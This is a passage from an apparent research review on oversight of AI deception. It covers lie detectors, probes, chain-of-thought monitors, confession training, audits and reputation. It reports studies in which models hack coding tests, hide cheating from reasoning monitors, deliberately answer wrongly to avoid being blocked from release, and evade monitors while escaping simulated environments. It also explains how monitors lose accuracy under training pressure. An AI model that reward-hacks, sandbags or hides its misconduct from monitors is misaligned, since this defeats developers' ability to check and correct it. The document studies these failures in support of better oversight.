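In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. They used GRPO-style training and adjusted the drift penalty so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% of those from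 the largest. The decline with model size was clear for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, but uncertain for weaker ones.

The larger models still had an incentive to lie. With detectors that caught at most 80% of lies, the larger reward models scored undetected lies above honest answers by a wider margin than the smaller ones did. The larger models ended up more honest mainly because their reference models lied less and the drift penalty kept them close to those models. The study therefore supports using a drift penalty, but it can't show how the largest models would behave under a weak one. Even 14% is a lot of undetected lies for a detector that originally caught 99%. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a fixed standard to count lies as undetected, and at least some of those lies might have triggered the more sensitive detector used in training.

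The results also depended on training the detector on lies similar to those it had to catch. A detector trained on conversations similar to DolusChat's, and set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat, flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of honest Llama answers and between 43% and 67% of honest Qwen answers. Experts would then have to review so many honest answers that the detector would save little work.

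Developers can avoid this expense by rejecting every flagged answer without a review. But then honest answers that the detector wrongly flags also get −1, so honest answers earn 1 − 2*f* on average, where *f* is the false positive rate. Honesty earns more than lying on average only if 3*t* − 2*f* is greater than 1. A detector that catches 99% of lies meets this condition even if it flags half of all honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise found that skipping the reviews didn't increase deception, even with a false positive rate of up to about 50%. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary results, however, deception in the runs without reviews rose again when the detection rate was between 90% and 100%, possibly because the false alarms taught the reward model more about what triggers the detector.

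### Using the detector's score as a reward

In these experiments, the detector affected training only through the labels. Developers can also turn its score directly into a reward, which should make evasion easier to learn. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used this approach successfully to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make fewer false factual claims and correct the ones it made. Probes on a frozen copy of the original model scored the attempted corrections, and training rewarded high scores.

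The complete system, which also used probes to find suspect claims as the model wrote, reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model on its own accounted for only 10 percentage points of this. The probes judged corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, so the model showed no sign of having learned to fool them. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change this. Their result is only indirect evidence about lying, because a model usually has nothing to gain from getting a fact wrong.

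The effect of training against a probe depends on whether the training algorithm can change the probe's reading directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared two ways of doing this training in models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the probe's score served only as a reward, the algorithm could lower it only by changing which answers the model gave, and the probe remained largely reliable. When the algorithm could also adjust the activations behind the score, the original probe became much less accurate. This happened even in tests where the unwanted behavior had become rarer, so a failing probe did not always mean the model was misbehaving. In most settings, a new probe fitted after training could still detect what the old one had missed.

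Training on fixed pairs again looks comparatively safe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes to make a model's language less toxic. To their surprise, probes could detect toxicity more easily after probe-guided DPO than after training with an ordinary text classifier. Retraining the probes afterwards restored their accuracy. However, toxic language is usually visible in the text, so a model has fewer ways to disguise it than to disguise a lie.

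### Making honesty easier to reward

When a model has no detector to evade, a simple comparison of average rewards can predict whether it will learn to be honest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied tasks in which one answer can never be verified. Suppose a model has to say whether a computer program contains a bug. If it says yes, it must give an input that makes the program fail, which software can check. If it says no, tests can't prove it right, so it gets a fixed reward *b* even if it is bluffing. A valid failing input earns *r*, and the model finds one with probability *p*. The model should learn to be honest if the average reward for trying to find one, *pr*, is greater than *b*.

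Every bluff earns the same reward, so training can't select a better-disguised one. Comparing *pr* with *b* predicted the results fairly well in tests with logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. When *pr* exceeded *b* at the start, no model ended up bluffing almost all the time. When *pr* was 5% below *b* in one set of logic puzzles, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Training had raised the models' success rate from 77% to about 86%, which made honest answers more rewarding than bluffs. In control runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Getting better at the tasks didn't increase these models' reward, and all of them collapsed into bluffing.

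Larger rewards for the honest answer were not always better. When *pr* was three times *b*, two models trained on programs started to report nonexistent bugs in about half of the correct programs. All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most settings had only one or two runs.

The models that ended up bluffing on one set of logic puzzles still represented the right answer internally. A probe fitted before training could separate true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and at its original threshold the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the false statements as true. The detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also still carried useful information about evasive answers after training, though its old threshold no longer worked.

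## What happens when the monitored channel is a model's own reasoning?

Developers need a trained probe to interpret a model's activations, but most leading models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is attractive evidence because it may show what a model intended, which its actions alone rarely do.

If a purchasing agent promises to pay on Friday and doesn't, the payment record is consistent with a technical fault, a change of mind or a plan to cheat. The agent's reasoning could show which it was. A note written before the promise, saying that the agent will keep the money whatever happens, suggests a lie, while one written on Thursday, after a better offer arrived, suggests that the agent changed its mind for gain.

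Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring a model's written reasoning for the "intent to misbehave". They also warned that some misbehavior would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might not last. The reasoning fails as evidence if it leaves out what mattered to the decision, or if it is in a form the monitor can't interpret, such as French when the monitor can process only English.

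### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it was in training. The model was learning to write software and earned a reward when its code passed automated tests. It found two ways of cheating that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them.

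The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the monitored model's actions and final outputs, while the other also read its reasoning. Both tricks leave recognizable phrases in the code, so the researchers could use a simple text search to check how many cases each version had caught.

| What the monitor could read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both tricks |
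|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The second monitor achieved this with nearly the same precision as the first. About 77% of its flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the first, and some of the rest were for other kinds of cheating. The model's reasoning was often explicit about cheating. In one case, the model wrote that a real solution would be hard and that the tests checked only one function, and it considered a way to "fudge" the result by making that function always report success.

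The 95% figure applies to two crude and very common tricks that people could easily recognize once they knew about them. Baker and colleagues found few cases of cheating that the monitor missed, but they hadn't searched systematically.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

If the monitor catches so much cheating, developers might want to penalize whatever it flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. To check whether it had cheated, they restored the original tests and reran its code. This method counts only one way of cheating, so the true rate may have been higher.

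They first trained the model without any penalty. It cheated more and more, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating halfway through training. They then trained another model, rewarding it only if its code passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. This model cheated less than the first one and wrote more correct solutions. But with more training it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model discussed several sensible ways to fix the code and which functions to inspect, then rewrote a test so that it would always pass.

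A simplified calculation shows how one rule can produce both results. Suppose the model can honestly solve a hard task 30% of the time, and cheating earns the reward unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 95% of the cheating that the model announces in its reasoning, but only 2% of the cheating it doesn't mention. Honest attempts then earn the reward 30% of the time, compared with 5% for announced cheating and 98% for unmentioned cheating. As with a lie detector, training can first make the model more honest and then reinforce the misconduct that the monitor misses. On tasks that the model can almost always solve honestly, it would gain little from hidden cheating.

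This is obfuscation, but the deception was only partly hidden. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and anyone who looked at the edited tests would have noticed the cheating. The experiment therefore shows that a model's reasoning can stop being informative, but not that the model could have fooled a monitor with full access.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject flagged solutions and request new ones, with up to 32 attempts per task. The monitor often rejected all 32 attempts from the model trained without a penalty, because that model cheated so often and its reasoning showed it. The model trained against the monitor could always produce a solution that the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly for this model but stayed low for the other.

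Early in training, the model with the penalty was better. A developer could in principle stop training at that point, but would need an independent measure of cheating to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could measure cheating only because they had built the tasks to make it possible. They suggest that developers may do better to leave the reasoning unpenalized and accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models so that they can still monitor them.

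### Selection without a penalty

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's flags only to find and repair faulty tests, so the model faced no penalty for revealing misconduct in its reasoning. They still warned that this practice might slowly favor misconduct the monitor can't detect.

Suppose a model exploits 100 faults and its reasoning reveals 95 of them. If the developers repair those 95, the model can still earn rewards from the other five, and training reinforces whatever it does there. The monitor now catches none of the remaining cheating, although neither the monitor nor the model has changed. Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened and expected any such pressure to be very slight. Unlike a penalty, a repair stops every model from exploiting the fault, including one that would have done so silently, so silence brings no advantage on that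 task.

They list other indirect pressures. If users can see a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, and choose between answers, their preferences may influence what the model writes. Penalizing a model for long reasoning could lead it to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally put limited pressure on some models' reasoning by letting it affect their rewards. It concluded in May 2026 that this was unlikely to have made the models substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts that conclusion, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of pressure may therefore do little harm, but nobody knows how much is safe.

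### Misconduct that the reasoning never mentions

Keeping the monitor out of training altogether may not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that depended only on their answers. They designed the rewards to favor something other than what the instructions asked for.

| Instruction | What the reward favored | Misconduct after training |
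|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Answers over the limit | 100% |
| Score two answers that people had rated equally good | The answer by Google's Gemini over the one by Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes all the tests | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% |

On average, the models did what the reward favored, against their instructions, in 87% of cases. Copies trained with the correct rewards did the same in 5% of cases. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answers, flagged only 18% of the misconduct.

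Models mostly kept discussing the instructions in their reasoning. They planned to stay within the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times as long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a more capable monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, helped only a little overall. It didn't help with the bias toward Gemini, because the reasoning rarely contained anything about that bias.

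A model's misconduct can therefore fail to show in its reasoning even if the model was never trained against a monitor. This can happen whenever training rewards the wrong conduct and the model can produce that conduct without writing about it. These rewards were unusually perverse because they directly contradicted the instructions. But when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward, two of the three models became even harder to monitor.

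It isn't clear that these models were hiding anything. Training may have made long answers more likely without the models forming any plan to break the limit, so there would have been no plan for them to write down. Yan and Hewitt offer a similar explanation, which is that the models reason about what is in the prompt, and the reward isn't mentioned there. If so, a penalty for bad faith would be hard to justify.

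Clean reasoning is weak evidence of good conduct when the monitor misses most cheating. Suppose half the agents in a group have cheated, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If it catches 95% of the cheats, an agent it doesn't flag has a 5% chance of having cheated. If it catches only 18%, that chance is 46%, barely below the 50% chance before anyone read the reasoning.

A monitor that also read the answers could catch every breach of the word limit by counting words. The bias toward Gemini would be harder to catch, because any single preference looks like an ordinary judgment and the pattern shows only when somebody compares many of them.

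### Teaching a model to state what it is rewarded for

Yan and Hewitt developed reward description training, which makes the reasoning more informative without requiring them to know beforehand what was wrong with the reward. The method starts from a record of which answers earned high and low rewards in a first training run. Another language model reads a selection of these answers and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favor. The researchers put each description into the prompt of an untrained model and keep the one that raises the model's reward the most.

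They then retrain the original model from the beginning, including the description in the prompt for half of its attempts. In those attempts, the model tends to mention the reward in its reasoning and to score higher, so training reinforces reasoning that mentions it. If every prompt included the description, the model would mention the reward in both good and bad attempts, and training would not favor mentioning it. The algorithm also treats each attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt without the description, so the model learns to state the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. After this training, one model wrote in a coding task, "We need to produce buggy solution".

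Yan and Hewitt measured the improvement with two versions of a score from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI first released in December 2025. The basic score is the true positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Question for the monitor | Ordinary training | With reward descriptions |
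|---|---|---|
| Did the model misbehave in this answer because of the faulty reward? | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Did this model train on the faulty reward? | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The two scores rose by 24 and 42 percentage points, and the share of misconduct that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The first score rose less, partly because the reasoning often revealed an attempt that then failed. For example, in the coding task, a model that meant to fail only some of the tests but failed all of them didn't count as misbehaving, so a monitor that correctly identified the model's intention lost points.

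The models were easier to catch, but misconduct fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the word-limit task. The method also led to more false accusations. Some models that had trained on the correct reward for judging answers now wrote that they should aim for a tie regardless of quality. The reward favored this, but it looked suspicious to the monitor.

A developer would benefit from using the new reasoning to find and correct the faulty reward. But penalizing the model for writing such sentences would recreate the conditions in which Baker and colleagues' model learned to leave them out.

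### How readable are current models?

Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. A monitor that read only the reasoning did far better than one that read only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning had made little difference at the scale used then. Developers could match a larger model's ability by letting a smaller one reason for longer, which made monitoring easier but cost more to run.

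In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models mostly couldn't control what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to. This result is also reassuring, because a model with so little control would find it hard to hide a plan it was reasoning about.

Later evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, points out that OpenAI also relies on monitoring Astra's reasoning for key evidence that the model is well behaved.

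OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for causes in two abilities that would help a model avoid monitoring: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what it writes. The first improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes in their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its plans may still write them down. This may be why Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability when they measured it directly.

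The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* reported from these tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model Astra could solve math problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about six minutes.

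The speed of this change surprised other researchers too. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Their later paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's limit on a broader set of tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin of error.

Relying on a monitor of the model's actions instead is also risky. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the institute's tests, recent models told to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment evaded such a monitor more often than earlier models did. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted.

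Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to evade. It made three models easier to monitor after other training had made their reasoning harder to read. One of the three had learned to obfuscate when it was trained against a monitor.

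### From coding tasks to promises

Baker and colleagues studied coding, and Yan and Hewitt studied short writing, judging and coding tasks. Nobody in these experiments made a promise to another party, so the 95% and 18% figures don't estimate how many broken promises a monitor would catch. However, the coding experiment does resemble bad faith in that the model had instructions to leave the tests alone, could have followed them, and broke them for gain.

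The best evidence on negotiation comes from Shi and colleagues' repeated games, in which agents often wrote their breaches into their private plans beforehand. Those agents faced no penalty for what they wrote, much like Baker and colleagues' model before its reward included the monitor's verdict. But models in the one-shot games often broke an announcement without acknowledging it, so even without a penalty, reasoning that doesn't mention a breach is weak evidence of good faith.

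Deception that takes more planning is probably also easier to detect in a model's written reasoning. A model can break many promises in a single step, such as sending a smaller payment, and may need no written reasoning to do so, just as it needed none to overwrite a test. Gaining a partner's trust over 50 rounds and then exploiting it requires more planning, which a model is more likely to write down. Monitors lose some of this advantage as models learn to do more without writing. Even when a model needs written reasoning, monitoring it can fail, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) suggests. That paper distinguishes why a model acted from which steps it took, and judging bad faith requires knowing why it acted.

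In one test of that question, Guan and colleagues gave a model the same cybersecurity problem with and without a warning that the model would not be released if it showed advanced knowledge. Any difference in its answers must come from the warning, so the monitor should find signs of the warning's effect in the reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that it would deliberately choose a wrong answer. Researchers could test promises the same way, by running a negotiation with and without a better offer from a rival. If the offer makes the agent break its promise more often, they can check whether its reasoning mentions the offer.

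In a real negotiation, the other side usually can't read the agent's reasoning, which may contain legitimate secrets such as the highest price its client would pay. The developer or the client can read it, but the client may profit from a broken commitment. Clients who choose or train agents by the money they bring in would also create the mismatch between prompt and reward that Yan and Hewitt studied. The agent would be prompted to keep its word but rewarded for profitable breaches. If their result carries over, the agent could write sincerely in its reasoning about honoring a deal and then break it.

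## Which arrangements make evasion less rewarding?

An agent that profits from breaking commitments will tend to break them where it isn't monitored, so closer monitoring of one channel may only move the misconduct to another. A good remedy raises the chance of detection in the channels the agent would move to and avoids penalizing honest agents. It also keeps working after agents have trained against it or developers have used it to select agents.

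### Checking at random

American polluters could cut their emissions on monitored days because the schedule was predictable. If the monitors had run on random days, no day would have been safe for polluting. Random audits of promises have the same advantage, because an agent can't save its breaches for unchecked deals if it doesn't know which deals will be checked. Accurate audits, even rare ones, also avoid punishing honest agents.

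But random audits can be spread too thin to deter anyone. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the policing of speeding to analyze whether schools should announce what a test will cover. He concluded that the best rule depends on how hard it is for students to learn and how much monitoring costs. When learning is hard, incentives need to be concentrated, so schools should announce exactly what the test requires.

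The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose a supplier makes ten promises a month and gains 2 from each one it breaks, while the buyer can audit only one. The supplier keeps a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least 2.

| What the buyer audits | Promises kept if the penalty is 10 | Promises kept if the penalty is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten, at random | 0 | 10 |
| One of five that it names in advance, at random | 5 | 5 |
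| One that it names in advance | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 10, an audit spread over all ten promises gives an expected penalty of only 1 for each breach, so the supplier breaks them all. Naming five promises doubles the expected penalty on those five, which is just enough to make the supplier keep them. With a penalty of 30, the expected penalty is 3 for each breach even when the audit is spread over all ten. That is enough to make the supplier keep every promise, so the buyer does better to name none.

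Concentrated audits work only if the agent can't move its misconduct out of the audited group. If the buyer announces that it will audit orders above $1,000, a supplier may split them into orders of $900. The buyer could instead vary when it audits. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policing strategy, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

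Choosing deals to audit at random offers little protection if every audit misses the same kind of breach, because an agent can learn what the auditor overlooks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on coding tasks in which it could cheat. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were as accurate or more accurate before training.

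### Making confession cheaper than silence

Audits are expensive, and an agent that admits a breach doesn't need to be audited. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyzed how much leniency to offer in return for a confession. In their basic model, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have caused harm, while anyone who confesses pays a fixed amount instead.

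Suppose the authority examines one agent in four and the penalty for a broken promise is 8, so a breach carries an expected penalty of 2. If the authority sets the penalty for a confessed breach at 2, an agent that has broken a promise does no worse on average by confessing. The expected penalty for a breach is still 2, so deterrence doesn't change, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. If 100 agents out of 1,000 break a promise and admit it, the authority examines a quarter of the other 900, or 225 agents instead of 250. Agents that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a sure penalty of 2 instead of a one-in-four chance of 8.

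The penalty for confessing must not fall below 2. If it were only 1, every agent that could gain between 1 and 2 from a breach would start breaking its promise and confessing.

Honest agents have no reason to confess to something they didn't do as long as confessing costs more than they expect to lose from a false accusation. With the fallible investigator from the flood example and a penalty of 10, a cheat expected to lose 2 and an honest supplier only 0.25. If a confession costs 2, the honest supplier expects to lose less by not confessing.

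Self-reporting does much less to reduce evasion. If an examination exposes a disguised breach only 10% of the time, an agent that keeps quiet expects to lose 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.25, so it won't accept a penalty of 2 for confessing. The authority could draw out such confessions by lowering that penalty to 0.25, but then the penalty would deter hardly any breaches. Leniency mostly leads agents to confess breaches that the authority had a good chance of finding anyway.

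### Training models to confess

Developers can also train AI models to confess. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model admitted when it was false.

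The researchers tested the model on longer tasks, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective, while the trained model almost always did. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had no secret objective. Under longer questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this held even when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to tell.

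These confessions came from a model trained both to make the mistakes and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit false answers that were already in the conversation, it revealed no details of its secret objectives. As a side effect, the method also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. The model may therefore have confessed partly because it had become more likely to ignore instructions, including the instruction to keep a secret.

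The trained model carried out its secret objectives as often as before and evaded a separate monitor just as well. It also reported the objectives it had been given, whether or not it had achieved them. Those objectives came from written instructions, so the results may not apply to a habit that a model learned in training and can't describe.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers some evidence that models describe their own habits badly. The models' direct predictions of their own behavior correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and they understated their harmful conduct. They were responding to abstract descriptions of a situation, which is harder than admitting to something that has just happened. Still, a negotiator learns little by asking an AI agent in advance whether it tends to break promises.

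Li and colleagues didn't test whether confession survives further training. If confessing reduced the reward for the task, the model would learn not to confess. A developer can avoid this by scoring the task and the confession separately, so that admissions don't affect the task reward and accurate confessions earn their own. But the model then keeps its reward for the misconduct, so the confession informs the developer without deterring the misconduct. Someone must also judge whether the confession is accurate, and the model may learn to satisfy that judge by admitting only minor faults.

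### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can also leave a detector out of training and use it only to check the resulting model. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the advantage with a calculation. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a model with acceptable aims. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, but small changes are enough to make a bad model pass.

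If the developer penalizes models in training for failing the test, the bad ones will probably learn to pass it, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being good. If the developer instead uses the test only after training, to discard models that fail, 9 good and 9 bad models out of 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. The developer has to train between five and six models on average to find one that passes.

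This calculation assumes that each new model is a fresh random draw. In practice, developers adjust the next attempt after a failure, so the detector's verdicts begin to shape the models. Suppose that 10 of the first 100 models are honest, 84 deceive in a plain way and 6 in a disguised way. The detector passes 90% of the honest models, 5% of the plain deceivers and 80% of the disguised ones. The developer then bases the next 100 models on those that passed, and each new model behaves like the one it is based on.

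| Round of selection | Deceptive models that pass | Honest share of the models that pass | Honest share if the detector had stayed as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 76% | 70% | 99% |

Selection has removed nearly all the plain deceivers and kept the disguised ones, even though nobody has trained a model on the detector's score. The detector still raises the share of honest models, but a developer who relies on its original accuracy would be badly overconfident by the third round.

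*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that even a single summary score carries information about the held-out test if it repeatedly influences which version developers choose or when they stop. It recommends a final test that has played no part in development. Models may also guess what a hidden test contains. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a study of programs that language models wrote under selection pressure, 3 of the 12 task descriptions revealed test settings that were supposed to be hidden. Another program was specialized for a setting that a model could have guessed from general knowledge.

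A second detector helps only if it has different weaknesses. Wong and colleagues penalized a model whenever one language-model judge flagged it for cheating, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which played no part in training, fell by 30% to 34%. The model had apparently found tricks that work on language-model judges in general. A better held-out check would use another kind of evidence, such as payment records. New test questions can show that a model has memorized old cases, but if the same judge marks the answers, they can't show that the model has learned to fool the judge.

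Training on a detector can be better than holding it back. A reply to the Alignment Forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test may produce more good models even as it makes the test less informative. If training on the test raised the share of good models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of a good model, compared with 50% if it held the test back. Training with Cundy and Gleave's most accurate lie detectors did make models more honest. The reply adds that repeated attempts aren't independent. If the same people devised all the methods, a string of failures suggests that the remaining methods are bad too.

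### Pooling evidence through reputation

Detectors examine what an agent writes or computes, while a reputation system pools what its past partners know about how it behaved. Suppose an honest supplier fails to deliver 5% of the time because of accidents, and a cheating one fails 20% of the time. After three deals, a buyer has an 86% chance of having seen no failures from the honest supplier and a 51% chance with the cheat. Over 30 deals pooled from different buyers, those chances fall to 21% and about 0.1%. Pooling also makes it harder for a cheat to escape detection by moving to a new partner, unless it can also change its name.

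Knowing which agents are unreliable is only useful if the others act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. Each deal settled five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to make its objections look like ordinary bargaining. After each negotiation, the other agents read the public record and gave everyone a trust score. They carried only these scores into the next negotiation.

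The researchers compared three ways of scoring. The agents used a fixed list of measures, chose their own criteria, or reported how many good and bad acts they had seen, and software turned these counts into a score. In simplified form, the software's rule is

trust = (good acts + 1) / (good acts + bad acts + 2).

An unknown agent starts at 0.5, and one with six good acts and two bad ones scores 0.7. Older evidence gradually counts for less.

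By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the method. But seeing the scores did not by itself significantly increase the number of agreements, even though every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur.

Sarker and colleagues then gave agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with instructions on how to use them. In a version of the game with one tough negotiator among the honest agents, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, with the largest gain, from 35.5% to 66%, coming with the software's scores. Better use of the same information could therefore have prevented at least 30% to 47% of the failures. Agents with the same instructions but a fixed score of 0.5 for everyone did worse, so the scores mattered too. In a version with two tough negotiators,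 the gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and the instructions made no clear difference to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The agents' private reasoning suggests why they left so much unused. Many deals failed because one tough but honest agent voted no along with the saboteur. The honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but in only 0.8% of cases did it realize that the saboteur's vote meant its own would decide the outcome.

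Hard bargaining and sabotage can look alike in public, and the system's mistakes sometimes harmed honest agents. When the Gemini agents used the fixed list of measures and voted on a proposal from an agent they distrusted, the proposer was usually an honest but tough negotiator rather than the saboteur.

The experiment didn't test whether trust scores stay reliable when an agent learns to raise its own, because the saboteur followed fixed instructions and never learned from its scores. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave about three-quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction. A saboteur that learned this might compromise on small points and still block the deal. The actual saboteur also broke no promises, so the results show how agents use evidence about each other, but not how well they detect broken commitments.

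### What each mechanism assumes about observation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested six language models in four games where each player gains by defecting. On their scale, 0% is the average payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it assumes about observation | Average payoff |
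|---|---|---|
| None | Players see nothing of each other's past conduct | 7% |
| Reputation, with the history of past partners | Players see a new partner's recent actions and those of the players it met | 23% |
| Reputation, without that history | Players see a new partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Repeated play | Players see the recent actions of the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | A trusted third party sees who has delegated to it, and moves for them under a published plan | 70% |
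| Contract | Software sees every action and makes the agreed payments | 80% |

Reputation did poorly even though every record was accurate. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Adding information about a partner's past partners seemed to make things worse, though the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. In theory, both that version of reputation and repeated play can sustain full cooperation, so the problem seems to lie in how the models used the information.

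Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% with repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell further without any mechanism. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models. None of them could learn new ways to evade a contract, and they had little opportunity to do so because the software monitored every action.

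Outside such games, the reports may be false. A buyer may invent a complaint to get a refund, and a competitor may invent one to win customers. Suppose partners complain about every broken promise and also about 10% of the kept ones. The honest supplier that fails 5% of the time then draws complaints on 14.5% of its deals, and the cheat that fails 20% of the time draws them on 28%. The cheat therefore draws only about twice as many complaints as the honest supplier, instead of the four times as many it would draw without false complaints. More ratings can make up for random false complaints, but not for an organized campaign. Tewolde and colleagues point out the related difficulty that everyone else has to judge a dispute between two players correctly.

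Ratings also cover only what partners can see. When the managers in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment had a reputation to protect, they mostly gave up lies that could expose them but kept telling deniable ones. A supplier with hundreds of good ratings for punctual delivery may still mislead customers about where its fruit comes from, and its high score would make that lie easier to believe.

### Commitments that are easier to verify

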